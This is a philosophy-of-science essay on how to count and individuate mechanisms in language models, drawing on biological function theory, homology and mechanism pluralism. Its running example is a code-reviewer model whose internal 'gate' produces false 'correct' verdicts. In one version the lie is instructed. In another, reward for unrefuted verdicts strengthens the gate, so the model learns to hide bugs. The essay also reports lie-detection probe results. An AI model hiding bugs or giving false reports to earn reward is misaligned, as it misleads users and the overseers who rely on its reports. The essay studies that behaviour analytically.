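Histories can also overlap. The reward-trained model might have inherited a gate that earlier fine-tuning had favoured for following instructions, and the later reward might only have strengthened it. Millikan suggests that a trait with a new use has probably been under recent selection for that use, but she doesn't say how much an effect must have contributed to count as a function, because she thinks a precise threshold would serve no theoretical purpose. That is reasonable for biology, but the theory then gives no definite count for a gate that the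 new reward strengthened only a little.

### Swampman and copied weights

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp. The lightning destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes on with Davidson's life without his friends noticing any difference. But Swampman has no ancestors, and no process of selection shaped his organs. According to the selected-effect theory, his heart therefore has no function, even though it pumps blood as well as Davidson's did.

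Millikan accepts this result for a similar case, in which scattered molecules happen to form a double of the reader. She says that when the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no proper function. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which resembles gold closely enough to mislead people who know well what the word "gold" means. She adds that nothing remotely as complex as a living body has ever come about without the right sort of history. In the actual world, a thing's present structure is therefore excellent evidence of its function, much as litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid. But its structure doesn't give it that function, just as turning litmus red doesn't make something an acid.

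Exact duplicates of neural networks are common because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Ordinary copies are consistent with the theory, since Millikan's definition covers copies and copies of copies. The gate in a copied file therefore has the same function as the gate that training rewarded.

Weights set by hand are a harder case. Suppose an engineer who has never seen the trained model builds a gate from scratch to test a lie detector, and happens to arrive at the same weights. The gate's function then comes from the engineer's purpose, not from reward. If a random number generator produced the same weights, the gate would have no function and couldn't malfunction. The trained, hand-built and randomly generated models would have identical weights and respond identically to every prompt, but the theory would treat their gates differently.

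A defender can accept this, because functions in this theory were never meant to summarise behaviour. It is still a serious problem for anyone who counts mechanisms in order to detect or remove them, since a detector that uses only weights and activations can't work on one of these files and fail on another. The problem is smaller in practice than the example suggests, because a large model's weights come from training, and editing a few by hand doesn't change the history of the rest.

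### Does a past function do any work now?

Many people feel that a real function should be doing something now. In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter attribute this assumption to eliminativists, who think that functions, if there were any, would have to exist now and be causally active. Neander concedes that a history of selection doesn't meet that standard.

Millikan says biologists ask both how a trait contributes to the workings of an organism and why the trait is there. She thinks Cummins's functions answer the first question and proper functions the second. Cummins claims that the genetic plan, not the part's effect, explains why an organism has a part. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If some of an animal's ancestors survived because their hearts pumped, then pumping helps explain why the animal exists, and therefore why its heart does. Likewise, the gate's weights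 explain its false verdict, but it has those weights partly because that verdict succeeded in the past.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give an example in which a neural network's history explains something that a diagram of it does not. A bank's network gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with its roughly 150,000 weighted connections, but nothing in it answers her question. The bank then explains that its programmers trained the network to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same starting program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliations.

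The story gives a good reason to consult the training history, but it doesn't show that history is part of what the mechanism *is*. Different training data would have produced different weights, so a defender of causal roles can say that the two networks would differ in present structure anyway. That defender can also agree that reward explains why the gate is there, just as we can explain how a bridge came to be built without treating its construction as part of how it carries traffic. The selection view is stronger when something has gone wrong, as with the gate that is stuck on.

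### The charge of circularity

The philosopher Bence Nanay objected in 2010 that the theory seems circular, because its definition of a heart relies on hearts already being identified. Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, sets out the steps. On this theory, an organ has the function of pumping blood because it is a heart and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but it is a heart because it has that function.

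Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (2012). As Capraru reconstructs their answer, the explanation needn't mention hearts. It can say that this organ comes from a lineage of organs that selection has recently favoured for pumping blood. The organ's function then explains why it is a heart, without circularity. Nanay objected that identifying the lineage is itself circular, since my heart belongs to the same lineage as my mother's heart, and not her liver, because both organs are hearts.

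Capraru breaks the lineage into short steps. If my kidneys are on the same lineage as my parents' kidneys, and theirs are on the same lineage as my grandparents', then mine are on the same lineage as my grandparents'. We can repeat this step back to a primate that lived ten million years ago without ever comparing its kidneys with mine. Each step requires only that a child inherits from its parents the developmental processes that built the organ, and biologists can describe that inheritance in terms of genes, cells and chemical signals. The step from parent to child doesn't depend on function, even if, as Neander and Rosenberg have argued elsewhere, the classification of organs across distant species does.

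This answer suits neural networks unusually well. A single update usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a researcher could trace the gate back through saved versions by its location and its effect on nearby activations, without asking what it is for, until reaching a version with no gate. Roloff notes that, on any selected-effect theory, the first instance of a new trait has no function of its own unless an older mechanism confers one. The first trace of the gate might therefore have been an accident, and later versions would have gained a function as training rewarded what the earlier ones did.

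A lineage alone is too broad to define a kind of part, since the gill arches of jawless fish and the ear bones of mammals belong to the same lineage. According to Garson, Neander and Rosenberg therefore divide lineages where selection pressures change. In a model's history, the start of training on a new reward would be such a point. Dividing the history this way requires a record of the rewards but no prior list of mechanism types, so circularity is not a good reason to reject the selection view of neural networks.

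### What the designers wanted

Language models are artefacts, and people usually explain what an artefact is for by saying what its designer or user wanted. Garson presents the selected-effect theory as a theory of biological functions, and says that a failure to cover artefacts wouldn't count against it. The theory may therefore not apply to language models at all.

Suppose instead that the developers' intentions fix the functions, and that the developers who rewarded unrefuted verdicts wanted accurate code reviews. A gate that hides bugs then has no function, and every false verdict it produces is a malfunction of the model. The same verdict is a success by the standard of selection, as long as nothing refutes it. The instructed lie does what the operator wanted on either standard. Both approaches separate the two lies, but they differ on whether the reward-trained model is working properly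 when it misleads someone.

Philosophers have not settled which approach suits artefacts. According to *Rethinking Functions*, one side in a recent exchange suggests that artefacts may need a different account from biological traits, but also that selection can explain the functions of artefacts. Their opponents think that an account based on contributions to goals handles novel traits and new artefacts better. *Selection is Inescapable* replies that such an account requires an effect to be regular, so it is unclear how the first example of a new device could have a function before it has done anything regularly.

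Millikan's definition covers artefacts as well as organs, so it allows for functions that come from intention as well as from selection. A model can have a derived function, which comes from its developers' purpose, while a part of it has a direct function, which comes from the rewards they gave. Garson mentions a biological parallel in selfish DNA, which inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the chromosomes. He suspects that such stretches can have functions of their own just because they out-copy others. Likewise, a bug-hiding gate could work exactly as training shaped it, inside a code reviewer that doesn't do what its developers intended. Retraining the gate to hide bugs more reliably would then make the reviewer worse.

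## The view that sameness comes from common descent

Suppose the developers of the code reviewer retrain it, and the gate that used to keep bugs out of its answers now keeps users' home addresses out of them. If we classify mechanisms by selected function, the gate is now a different mechanism, but it is in the same place in the network and most of its weights have barely changed. An anatomist would probably call it the same part with a new use. Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", and comparative anatomists still identify parts in much this way.

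Owen thought that homologous organs followed a common plan. Since Darwin, biologists have explained them by inheritance, and the standard definition of *homology* is now sameness due to common descent. Biologists call a similarity *analogy*, or convergence, when it arose independently because similar demands favoured similar solutions. A human arm and a whale's flipper differ in shape and use, but both come from the forelimb of a shared ancestor, so they are homologous. Vertebrates and octopuses both have camera-like eyes but evolved them separately, so the eyes are analogous.

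The descent view applies the same test to mechanisms in language models, with a common base model as the ancestor.

Griffiths (2006) explains in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation* that homologies form groups within groups. A sparrow's wing and a flamingo's wing are homologous as bird wings. Bird wings and lizards' front legs are homologous as forelimbs, and these forelimbs are homologous to the front fins of lobe-finned fish. Homology doesn't come in degrees, just as being a bird doesn't, so a bird's wing isn't only partly homologous to a fin.

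### Homologous as what?

Bats and birds both inherited their forelimbs from an ancestor that couldn't fly, and wings later evolved separately in each group. As Rosenberg and Neander (2009) note in *Are Homologies (Selected Effect or Causal Role) Function Free?*, the two limbs are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings. Whether two structures are homologous therefore has no answer until we specify what they are being compared as. Griffiths quotes the biologist Brian Hall's rule that biologists should always say "homologous as limbs, homologous as digits, homologous as a developmental process", and so on.

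The rule is needed because homology at one level does not guarantee homology at another. *Homology thinking* (Ereshefsky, 2012) gives Hall's example of fingers and toes. In most four-limbed animals, the digits separate in the embryo because the cells between them die. In newts and salamanders, they separate because the digits grow at a different rate from the tissue around them. Hall still counts the digits as homologous. According to *Modularity, homology, heterochrony*, the embryologist Gavin de Beer had already recognised that parts can be homologous without sharing genes or an embryonic tissue layer.

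The camera eye of a vertebrate and the compound eye of an insect evolved separately as eyes, but they share genetic machinery. Griffiths says that this machinery may once have helped to form a patch of light-sensitive tissue, before either kind of eye existed. In both insects and vertebrates, switching on one of the shared genes, Pax6, in the wrong part of the body can make an extra eye grow there. Biologists use the term *deep homology* when structures that evolved separately share inherited genetic machinery. *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (2009) extends the idea to limbs and to the giant horns of beetles, which also arose when evolution modified gene circuits that early animals already had.

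A shared gene isn't enough to make two structures homologous, though. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* gives the example of *Distal-less*, a gene that helps to build structures as different as butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of four-limbed animals.

Homology can also hold within a single body. The vertebrae in one spine are *serially homologous*, meaning they are repeats of one unit. Some biologists deny that this is real homology, because one vertebra isn't the ancestor of the next. Ereshefsky thinks the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since there is some evidence that serial homologues come from a single developmental mechanism that evolution later duplicated.

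### Between homology and convergence

Suppose two beetle species inherited from a hornless common ancestor a gene circuit that shapes legs, and each later used this circuit to grow a horn. The horns arose separately, so they aren't homologous as horns. But they are alike largely because both species inherited the same circuit and put it to the same new use. This is *parallelism*, the independent recruitment of the same inherited resource in two related lineages.

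In ordinary convergence, external demands explain the similarity. In parallelism, part of the explanation is inside the organisms, because the inherited circuit made one solution much easier to reach than others. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether one of the species would have grown much the same horn without the circuit. If so, shared ancestry explains very little, and the case is close to convergence.

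Biologists disagree about how to classify parallelism. *Parallelism, deep homology, and evo-devo* describes one proposal that groups it with homology and another that drops the term and treats every independent origin as convergence. Hall's rule makes the choice less important, because we can fully describe the case by saying that the beetles' circuits are homologous as circuits but their horns are not homologous as horns.

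### What does the sameness consist in?

Rosenberg and Neander object that common descent can explain why two parts are the same but can't constitute their sameness. All living things have a common ancestor, so if descent were enough, every type of organ would be the same as every other. Biologists have to specify the trait before they can call two parts homologous, and Rosenberg and Neander argue that they often specify it by its selected function.

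Their main example is a series of skeletal parts that ends in the mammalian ear. Two tiny ear bones, the malleus and the incus, are homologous to the articular and the quadrate, which form the jaw hinge in reptiles. Both pairs are homologous to parts of the arches that support the gills in jawless fish. Biologists usually call parts homologous because they occupy similar positions relative to other parts, because they share a detail that has no function, or because a chain of intermediate forms connects them, with each link meeting one of the first two criteria. An ear bone and a gill arch differ in position, shape and even material, since the gill arches of early fish were cartilage, so the case for their homology depends mainly on the chain of intermediate forms.

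Rosenberg and Neander argue that biologists used function to put this chain together. In *Morganucodon*, a small mammal of the Triassic period, the quadrate and articular served for both biting and hearing. Jawless fish had several gill arches, so the first could become a jaw while the others went on supporting gills. The jaw of the early ancestors of mammals had more bones than it needed for biting, so some could move to the ear. The sequence is believable because selection could have favoured each step. Rosenberg and Neander then divide the chain where selection changed, into gill supports, jaw hinges and ear bones.

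Griffiths thinks this gets the order wrong. In his view, biologists identify parts by homology and only then assign them selected functions. Anyone who assigns a selected function has already identified a lineage, but two parts can be homologous without having any function, such as a harmful mutation found in two species. Rosenberg and Neander accept that functions depend on lineages but deny that biologists can usually pick out the lineages without thinking about functions.

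Griffiths replies that standard accounts divide this series of bones into five forms, not three, because they count one form each for mammals, reptiles, bony fish, sharks and rays, and jawless fish. The changes of function also don't exactly match the changes of name. A reptile's quadrate already carries vibrations from the ground, so this line of bones had a part in hearing before it reached the mammalian ear. The first jaws may have evolved to move water through the gills and become useful for feeding only later. For an anatomist, the main difference between the quadrate and the incus is that the quadrate is fused to the skull.

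Rosenberg and Neander answer that use may be part of what makes something a cup, even though we can easily tell a cup from a saucer by shape. They also count the reptile's quadrate as evidence for their view, because the bone has two functions and they think biologists rely on links of this kind.

### The appeal to development

Griffiths thinks ordinary measurements can meet the demand for a specification. When biologists compare a stretch of DNA in several species, they can record which chemical unit is at each position without knowing what the stretch is for. They then infer from the whole pattern which matches came from a common ancestor. Anatomists can do something similar with a bone's shape, or with what a muscle now does.

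A harder problem is that hearts, unlike organisms, don't reproduce. A child's body builds its own heart, so we also need to explain what makes it the same part as the parent's heart. On the developmental approach that Griffiths describes, two parts are homologous if our theory of how organisms grow treats them as instances of the same developmental phenomenon. This covers repeated parts such as vertebrae, and also damaged ones, because a vertebra whose growth was disturbed can still be a vertebra. Griffiths's example is his own damaged third lumbar vertebra. He concludes that we don't need selected functions to explain why a deformed heart is still a heart.

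According to Rosenberg and Neander, this only raises the same question about embryos, namely why a structure in a reptile's embryo is the same as one in a mammal's. They think the answer will often include the effect for which selection favoured the structure. They allow an exception for short stretches of DNA or protein, which can match molecule for molecule whether or not they have a function. Above that level, they say, the same trait can be built in so many ways that we often cannot identify it without referring to its function.

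The exception is small in biology but very large in neural networks. Weights are numbers at known addresses, and researchers can measure what a component now does by swapping activations. They can therefore specify the component before finding out what training rewarded, which makes Griffiths's position easier to defend for networks than for animals.

Building selection into the specification also risks circular reasoning. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2024), in *Adaptationism and trait individuation*, warn that if biologists use natural selection to divide organisms into traits, the claim that most traits are adaptations may be true only because they presupposed it. Likewise, someone who divided a network into parts by what reward had favoured couldn't cite those parts as evidence that reward had shaped the network.

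Rosenberg and Neander have a good point about faults, because we can use a gate's lineage to tell that a gate stuck in the "on" position is the same gate as before, but not that it is broken. Perhaps neither side has to be right about every use of the idea of a part. DiFrisco (2025) argues in *Character individuation* that functional, descriptive and developmental criteria divide organisms differently, and asks which criteria suit which scientific purposes.

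### Lineages of matching graphs

If lineage needs a specification, a causal graph could provide one. Otsuka, in *The Causal Homology Concept*, defines homology as a correspondence between developmental mechanisms due to common ancestry, and formalises it as an isomorphism of causal graphs over lineages. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of variables that preserves every arrow between them. Let $a$ be a common ancestor with descendants $b$ and $c$, and let $G_i$ be the causal graph of any individual $i$ on the lines of descent from $a$ to $b$ and from $a$ to $c$. The idea can then be written as the requirement that some smaller graph $H$ is present all the way along:

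$$\text{for every } i, \quad G_i \text{ contains a subgraph } H_i \text{ with } H_i \cong H.$$

Two matching graphs with no such line of descent between them would be analogous. If the line exists but $H$ disappears somewhere along it, the descendant has lost the mechanism or replaced it with a new one.

Otsuka's subject is organisms, but the definition gives an interesting result for the three designs for false reports. In the two designs with a gate, the cue $C$ turns on the gate $G$, and the output $O$ depends on the gate and on what the model represents as true, $T$:

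$$C \to G \to O \leftarrow T$$

One gate reverses the report and the other forces it to be "correct", but the arrows are the same. If homology requires only matching arrows, further training could turn the reversing gate into the forcing gate without replacing it. Biologists would say that the *character* had stayed the same while its *state* had changed. Ereshefsky makes this distinction for the mammalian forelimb, a single character whose states include an arm, a wing and a flipper. In the third design, the cue changes what the model represents as true, so the graph is $C \to T \to O$ and has no gate. There are therefore three mechanisms on the causal-role view, but only two if we compare just the arrows.

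Requiring every arrow to match may be too strict for living things, because the processes that build a part can change while the part persists, as happened with newts' digits. DiFrisco, Love and Wagner therefore look for a stable core, which they call a *character identity mechanism*. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* quotes their description of "cohesive units with a recognizable mechanistic architecture that is traceable through evolution". The events that trigger the core can change, and so can the form of the finished part. Cell types, tissues and organs would each have their own kind of core. *Reframing research on evolutionary novelty and co-option* argues that this idea describes how organisms recruit old mechanisms for new traits more precisely than the concept of deep homology does.

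In the code reviewer, the gate would be the obvious candidate for such a core. An order in the system prompt might trigger it in one model and an uncheckable claim in another, and the two models might use it to hide different things. But *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* also warns against assuming that every feature we can name has its own regulatory module, and having a word for deception is no evidence that a network has a single unit for it.

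### One model, two prompts

Ereshefsky quotes Günter Wagner's remark that the concept of homology applies to "anything that forms a lineage". Language models form lineages because developers copy a model's weights and train the copies further. But the simplest comparison involves no lineage. Luikham, for example, tested orders and incentives on a single network.

If activation swaps showed that both prompts turned on the same gate in that network, there would be one gate with two uses. Similarly, a person uses the same knees to walk and to climb stairs, and nobody would call the walking knees homologous to the climbing knees. Researchers would have to show that both prompts act through the same component in the trained network, and the training history would not help them decide whether there is one gate or two.

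The prompts might instead turn on two similar gates in different parts of the network, which would raise the question of serial homology. Molecular biologists call genes in one genome *paralogues* if they arose when a gene was duplicated. Ordinary training changes weights in place and doesn't copy components to other layers, so two such gates would more likely be analogous. An engineer could create real paralogues by copying a whole layer and inserting the copy elsewhere, and the record of that change would be evidence of their common origin.

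The same weights also process every token of the text. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) compares shared weights of this general kind to the repeated segments of an animal's body. The comparison is loose, because a spine contains many physical vertebrae, while a model that uses its gate on fifty tokens stores the gate only once.

### A base model and its reward-trained descendant

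Griffiths holds that parts don't descend directly from other parts, except for genomes, which can because they are present in the egg and sperm. Weights are like genomes in this way. A fine-tuned model starts with a copy of whatever the base model had, including any gate, rather than growing a new one from instructions as a child's body grows a new heart. This makes lineages easier to trace, but it also gives the developmental approach little to study, because there is no process of growth separate from training. Olah compares training both to evolution and to an embryo's development.

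Every weight in the final model has a predecessor at the same position in the base model. If that were enough for homology, everything in the network would be homologous to everything else, the absurd result that Rosenberg and Neander warned about. A useful claim of common descent has to specify whether the base model already contained a gate, or at least a component that later became one.

To find out, researchers would have to trace the gate back through the checkpoints, the versions of the weights saved during training. Suppose a component of the base model supplies false lines when the model writes dishonest characters in fiction. In a checkpoint from the middle of training, the same component might still do this while also suppressing some bug reports. This checkpoint would be the counterpart of *Morganucodon* and good evidence that the fiction component turned into the gate. On the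 descent view, the fiction component and the gate would be the same component, even though training had given it a new function.

The job could also have passed from one component to another. In reptiles the jaw hinges on the quadrate and the articular, but in mammals it hinges on two different bones. The animals in between had both joints, so the jaw kept working throughout the transition. If a network changed this way, the gates in its first and last versions might have the same role without being homologous as components. Only the intermediate checkpoints would show the transfer. It's also possible that the gate has no predecessor. Griffiths mentions the turtle's shell, which some biologists count as a novelty because it doesn't correspond to any earlier structure.

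Researchers who have the checkpoints have a much more complete record of ancestors than palaeontologists, who depend on whichever ones happened to fossilise. But parts of a network can be harder to follow than bones, because the direction that represents something in activation space can rotate during training, and the same role may gradually move to other neurons. Researchers then have to find a new alignment at each checkpoint, and if they allow very flexible alignments, they may seem to trace a gate that was never there.

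### Two fine-tunes of one base

If the instructed model and the reward-trained model in the running case came from the same base model, the relation between their gates depends on what that base model already contained.

| In the base model | In the two fine-tunes | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A working gate for false reports | Both keep the gate, with different cues | Homologous as gates |
| A component with some other use | Each turns the component into a gate | Homologous as components, parallel as gates |
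| No component that both use | Each builds a gate from different parts | Analogous as gates |

The fiction component shows what evidence for parallelism would look like. When researchers disable it in the base model, dishonest characters start to tell the truth, but code reviews don't change, because the base model was already reporting bugs. When they disable it in either fine-tuned model, that model starts to report bugs again. If the training records also show that neither model learned from the other, each must have recruited the component independently. On the descent view, the models then share one inherited component but have two separately acquired gates, so whether they have one mechanism or two depends on which of these is counted.

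A further experiment would test whether the shared component explains the similarity. Researchers could disable it in the base model and keep it disabled while repeating both rounds of fine-tuning. If very similar gates appeared just as quickly elsewhere in the model, common ancestry would have mattered less than the demands of the two tasks. Biologists can't run the equivalent experiment for most traits, because it would require repeating millions of years of evolution with one gene circuit missing.

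Developers can also average the weights of two fine-tuned models to make a third, so that a single gate has two parents. This has no close parallel in animals. The nearest case that Griffiths mentions is in plants, where two embryonic rudiments that usually form separate parts can fuse into one. Some biologists call the fused part partly homologous to each of the usual parts. For a gate in an averaged network, reporting both parents would be clearer than assigning it to one line of descent.

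### Two models trained from scratch

Similar mechanisms in two separately pretrained models are analogous at most, because the models have no common ancestor to inherit a mechanism from. Olah reports that every vision network he had studied contained detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine detail. He compares such recurring features to convergent evolution, as when dolphins and bats independently evolved echolocation. But he cautions that biologists' familiar examples are shared abilities, whereas the networks share internal parts, and that may be more like the same mutation happening twice.

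*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that systems that solve hard tasks efficiently will tend to resemble one another, because hard tasks have few minimal solutions. The argument is about artificial networks and brains, and it may not apply to deception. Calling a buggy program correct isn't a hard task, and the three designs for false reports already show several simple ways to do it. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues against strong claims of universality, because perceptual systems differ systematically. It notes that networks with very different designs and training can match brain data about equally well, especially when researchers allow flexible mappings. Two models' gates could likewise look alike only because the method of comparing them is too permissive.

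Better evidence of descent would come from details that make no difference to what a model does, the kind of evidence Darwin emphasised for organisms. If a layer has ten hidden units, we can reorder them, moving their connections with them, without changing the function the network computes. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, so two networks that started from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same one. If corresponding units are in the same positions throughout two large models, the models almost certainly share ancestral weights. But the common ancestor might be only a random starting network, in which case the units would be homologous but the gates would not.

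The case is less clear when one model learns from another's outputs. Developers often train a new model on an older one's answers, and the new model may pick up its habits, including false verdicts. Shared quirks, such as supporting verdicts with the same pointless phrase, would help to show this. The habit would have a line of descent, since the older model's answers caused the newer model's. But the newer model wouldn't have received any of the weights that produced those answers, and could have built an entirely different mechanism. Following Hall, we could call the false verdicts homologous as behaviour and the circuits analogous, or simply different.

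Training one model on another's outputs is more like learning to make a tool by looking at finished examples than like the sideways transfer of genes between species, in which a piece of DNA physically enters another genome. Molecular biologists call a gene acquired this way a *xenologue*. The equivalent for networks would be copying a block of weights from one model into another.

Cooney, Africa and Irving fine-tuned models to imitate the lies that the original model told when prompted. These models inherited both weights and behaviour from the original, so their lying behaviour descends from the instructed lying. Their mechanism for lying might also descend from the original's, but only if fine-tuning reused the component that the system prompt had activated. Researchers could begin to test this by disabling that component in the original and fine-tuned models and checking whether they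 all stop lying.

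## The view that the answer depends on the purpose of the classification

Researchers have to choose where a mechanism begins and whether to compare two parts as components or as gates, because a causal graph doesn't determine the first and a lineage doesn't determine the second. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argues that such choices are unavoidable.

Craver criticizes a popular theory of natural kinds, the categories that mark real divisions in nature. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, traces the theory to the philosopher Richard Boyd. On Boyd's account, the members of a kind tend to share a large cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps producing those properties together. This suggests that disputes about classification can be settled by finding the mechanisms and counting them. Craver replies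 that conventions enter "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of one type, and where a mechanism stops.

### Where convention enters

*In Response to Craver* (2016), an essay on the paper, argues in more detail that anything we might want to classify involves many mechanisms, and that whether we lump or split depends on which of them we look at. In the toy graph for false reports, the two sorts of lie are one kind if we look at the gate and two if we look at the cues, and both the gate and the cues are real causes. Craver accepts as many kinds as there are separable mechanisms, and thinks we should choose between conflicting classifications by what we are trying to "understand or to do".

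To decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type, we also have to choose a level of detail, and Craver finds nothing in nature that determines which level is right. He thinks a mechanism's boundary depends on our purposes too. The phenomenon the mechanism produces fixes the boundary, but we pick that phenomenon because we want to predict, explain or control it.

Taylor uses a dispute in psychology to show how hard the problem of detail can be to resolve. Psychologists distinguish several sorts of concept, including prototypes, which summarise what is typical of a category, and exemplars, which are memories of particular members. Edouard Machery thinks these have too little in common to form one kind, and that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". Daniel Weiskopf replies that people keep all concepts in long-term memory and can combine them, as when WOODEN and SPOON give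 WOODEN SPOON. Machery agrees, but says that the rules for storing different sorts of concept probably differ, and that each sort plays a different part when concepts are combined. Taylor thinks Machery is applying a strict standard and Weiskopf a loose one to much the same facts, and concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts are a natural kind.

The same argument could arise over two gates. One might keep a bug out of the answer by weakening the signal that registers it, and the other by adding an opposite signal a few layers later.

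Experiments may not remove the need to choose, as cognitive neuroscientists have found in studying the ability to inhibit a response. Two tasks are supposed to measure this ability. In the stop-signal task, people press a key when they see a face, unless a signal tells them to stop. In the Simon task, they may have to press a button on the left in response to something on the right. To check whether both tasks measure the same ability, researchers ask whether they engage the same mechanism in the brain. But Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) argue in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that this reasoning is circular. Researchers can't say whether two mechanisms are the same until they decide which differences matter and which are background, and to decide that, they need to know which ability they are studying. Francken and colleagues don't think this circularity makes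 progress impossible. They expect researchers to revise their ideas about tasks, abilities and mechanisms together, a little at a time.

Research on deception is circular in a similar way. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both examples in each training pair had the same unfinished fact as the assistant's reply, but one system prompt called the assistant honest and the other called it deceptive. They then tested the probes on two other datasets, AI Liar and Roleplaying. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive replies are identical, and only the situation in the system prompt makes one of them a lie. In Roleplaying, the situation is the same and the replies differ. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar,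 but the best score on Roleplaying was 0.706.

The model may use different mechanisms for the two sets of lies. Or it may use one mechanism for both, and the probes may have learned to detect how a prompt frames a reply, which helps only with AI Liar. Model size could also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

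### When should one kind become two?

Neuroscientists often rely on a rule that would make counting kinds simpler. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, calls it "No Dissociable Realization". Under this rule, a supposed kind should be split if it turns out to have two distinct realisers. The realiser of an activity is the set of parts and processes that carries it out.

His main example is memory. Surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M., to relieve life-threatening epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could still learn new skills, but he couldn't retain new facts or events. The argument for splitting memory goes as follows:

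1. Damage can disrupt memory for facts without disrupting memory for skills, and vice versa.
2. If damage can disrupt each of two phenomena without the other, they have distinct realisers.
3. So memory for facts and memory for skills have distinct realisers.
4. Instances of a natural kind have only one realiser, so two realisers mean two kinds.
5. So memory for facts and memory for skills are distinct kinds.

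Craver doesn't dispute the conclusion about memory, but he notes that an argument of the same form leads to a much stranger result. A disc looks bigger among small circles than among large ones, yet people who reach for it open their fingers by the right amount. Carbon monoxide poisoning left another patient, D.F., unable to recognise shapes by sight, but she could still put a letter through a slot. Different mechanisms therefore seem to produce conscious seeing and visual guidance of the hand. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran concluded from such evidence that the single, unified self is an illusion. By the same reasoning, we should abandon the concept of a mouse, since a mouse contains countless independent mechanisms.

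Craver solves this by restricting the rule to activities and properties. A part belongs to the realiser of an activity only if it helps to explain that activity, so when two sets of parts explain two different performances, we have good reason to recognise two activities. An entity such as a mouse, however, is made of everything inside it, regardless of what each part does. We ask how a mouse remembers, but we don't ask "how" about the mouse itself. Craver thinks the self is also an entity, so we can still treat it as one thing after discovering that it has many mechanisms.

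Even for activities, distinct realisers aren't enough to establish two kinds. Disease can damage one kidney and spare the other, but nobody infers that there are two kinds of filtering. Craver concludes that the mechanisms must also differ in context, such as what triggers them, or in history. Memory for skills and memory for events differ in both ways. People acquire skills by doing things and memories of events by living through them, and skill-like memory evolved earlier, since even sea slugs have it.

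Deceiving is an activity, so the restricted rule applies to it. If every order to deceive switched on two gates in different layers of a network, the gates would be like a pair of kidneys, and the rule wouldn't favour dividing them into two kinds. It would favour two kinds if one gate responded only to orders and the other only to claims that nobody can check, and researchers could disable either without affecting the other. The rule doesn't apply to a deceptive model, which is an entity, so finding ten separate mechanisms in a model wouldn't make it ten models.

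The second premise is weaker than it looks, especially for neural networks. Craver cites David Plaut's argument that damage can independently disrupt categories of memory that share one network. Similarly, if disabling some units stops the instructed lies but not the rewarded ones, the damage may have fallen unevenly on a single shared mechanism. The rule also requires splitting when the realisers differ but doesn't require lumping when they match, so it doesn't settle the case of two models whose parts match perfectly. And whether two realisers differ depends on the level of detail, so the problem in Craver's later paper returns.

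### Two functions, two questions

Godfrey-Smith (1993) holds a milder pluralism than Craver's. In *Functions: Consensus Without Unity*, he follows Millikan in holding that causal-role and selected-effect functions answer different questions, and he thinks philosophers should stop trying to merge them. For example, the claim that the myelin around some brain cells has the function of letting signals travel efficiently over long distances could help explain either how the brain performs complex tasks or why the myelin is there.

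The answers sometimes conflict. Suppose selection favoured a stretch of DNA because it regulated cell division, and a mutation in it now helps a tumour grow. For someone studying the tumour, the DNA's causal-role function is to contribute to that growth, but by the standard of selection the DNA is malfunctioning. The same could happen in a network if training had favoured a gate because it withheld home addresses, and a later, unrelated update made it withhold information about bugs as well.

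Philip Kitcher proposed to unite the two notions under the idea of design, which can come from human intention or from natural selection. Godfrey-Smith objects with a case from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes many invertebrates develop faster and end up smaller, and small fruit flies dry out more easily. In one Middle Eastern population the hot places are humid, so being small is safe there. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same chemical response to heat makes flies small where that is dangerous. On Kitcher's account, the response would have the function of adjusting the flies' size only in the Middle Eastern population. Godfrey-Smith replies that it has a causal role in both places, and that its usefulness in one of them is luck.

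A model's habit of agreeing with people, learned in pretraining, might likewise happen to earn reward when a developer starts to reward verdicts that no one refutes. The habit would contribute to false verdicts from the start of that training, before the new reward had selected for anything.

Griffiths similarly argues that heredity and selection produce two overlaid patterns among living things. A bat's wing belongs with a human arm by descent and with a bird's wing by adaptation, and neither grouping is a mistake.

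This pluralism allows several notions of sameness, but the facts might still settle the answer once we have picked one. Craver denies this, because we would still have to make choices about detail and boundaries. Causal roles have always involved such choices. According to Weber's *Causal Role Theories* (2026), Cummins deliberately made functions relative to the explainer's interests.

### Counting the lies

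Suppose the instructed model and the reward-trained model inherited their gate from the same base model. An order switches the gate on in the instructed model, while in the reward-trained model, a reward for verdicts that were not refuted strengthened the gate and connected it to claims that cannot be checked.

| Purpose | Sameness that matters | Number of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a lie now | A shared signal in the activations | One, if a single probe catches both lies |
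| Suppress it now | Causal role | One, if disabling the gate stops both |
| Predict the effects of further training | Descent, as a guide to the detailed weights | One gate, with two sets of connections to it |
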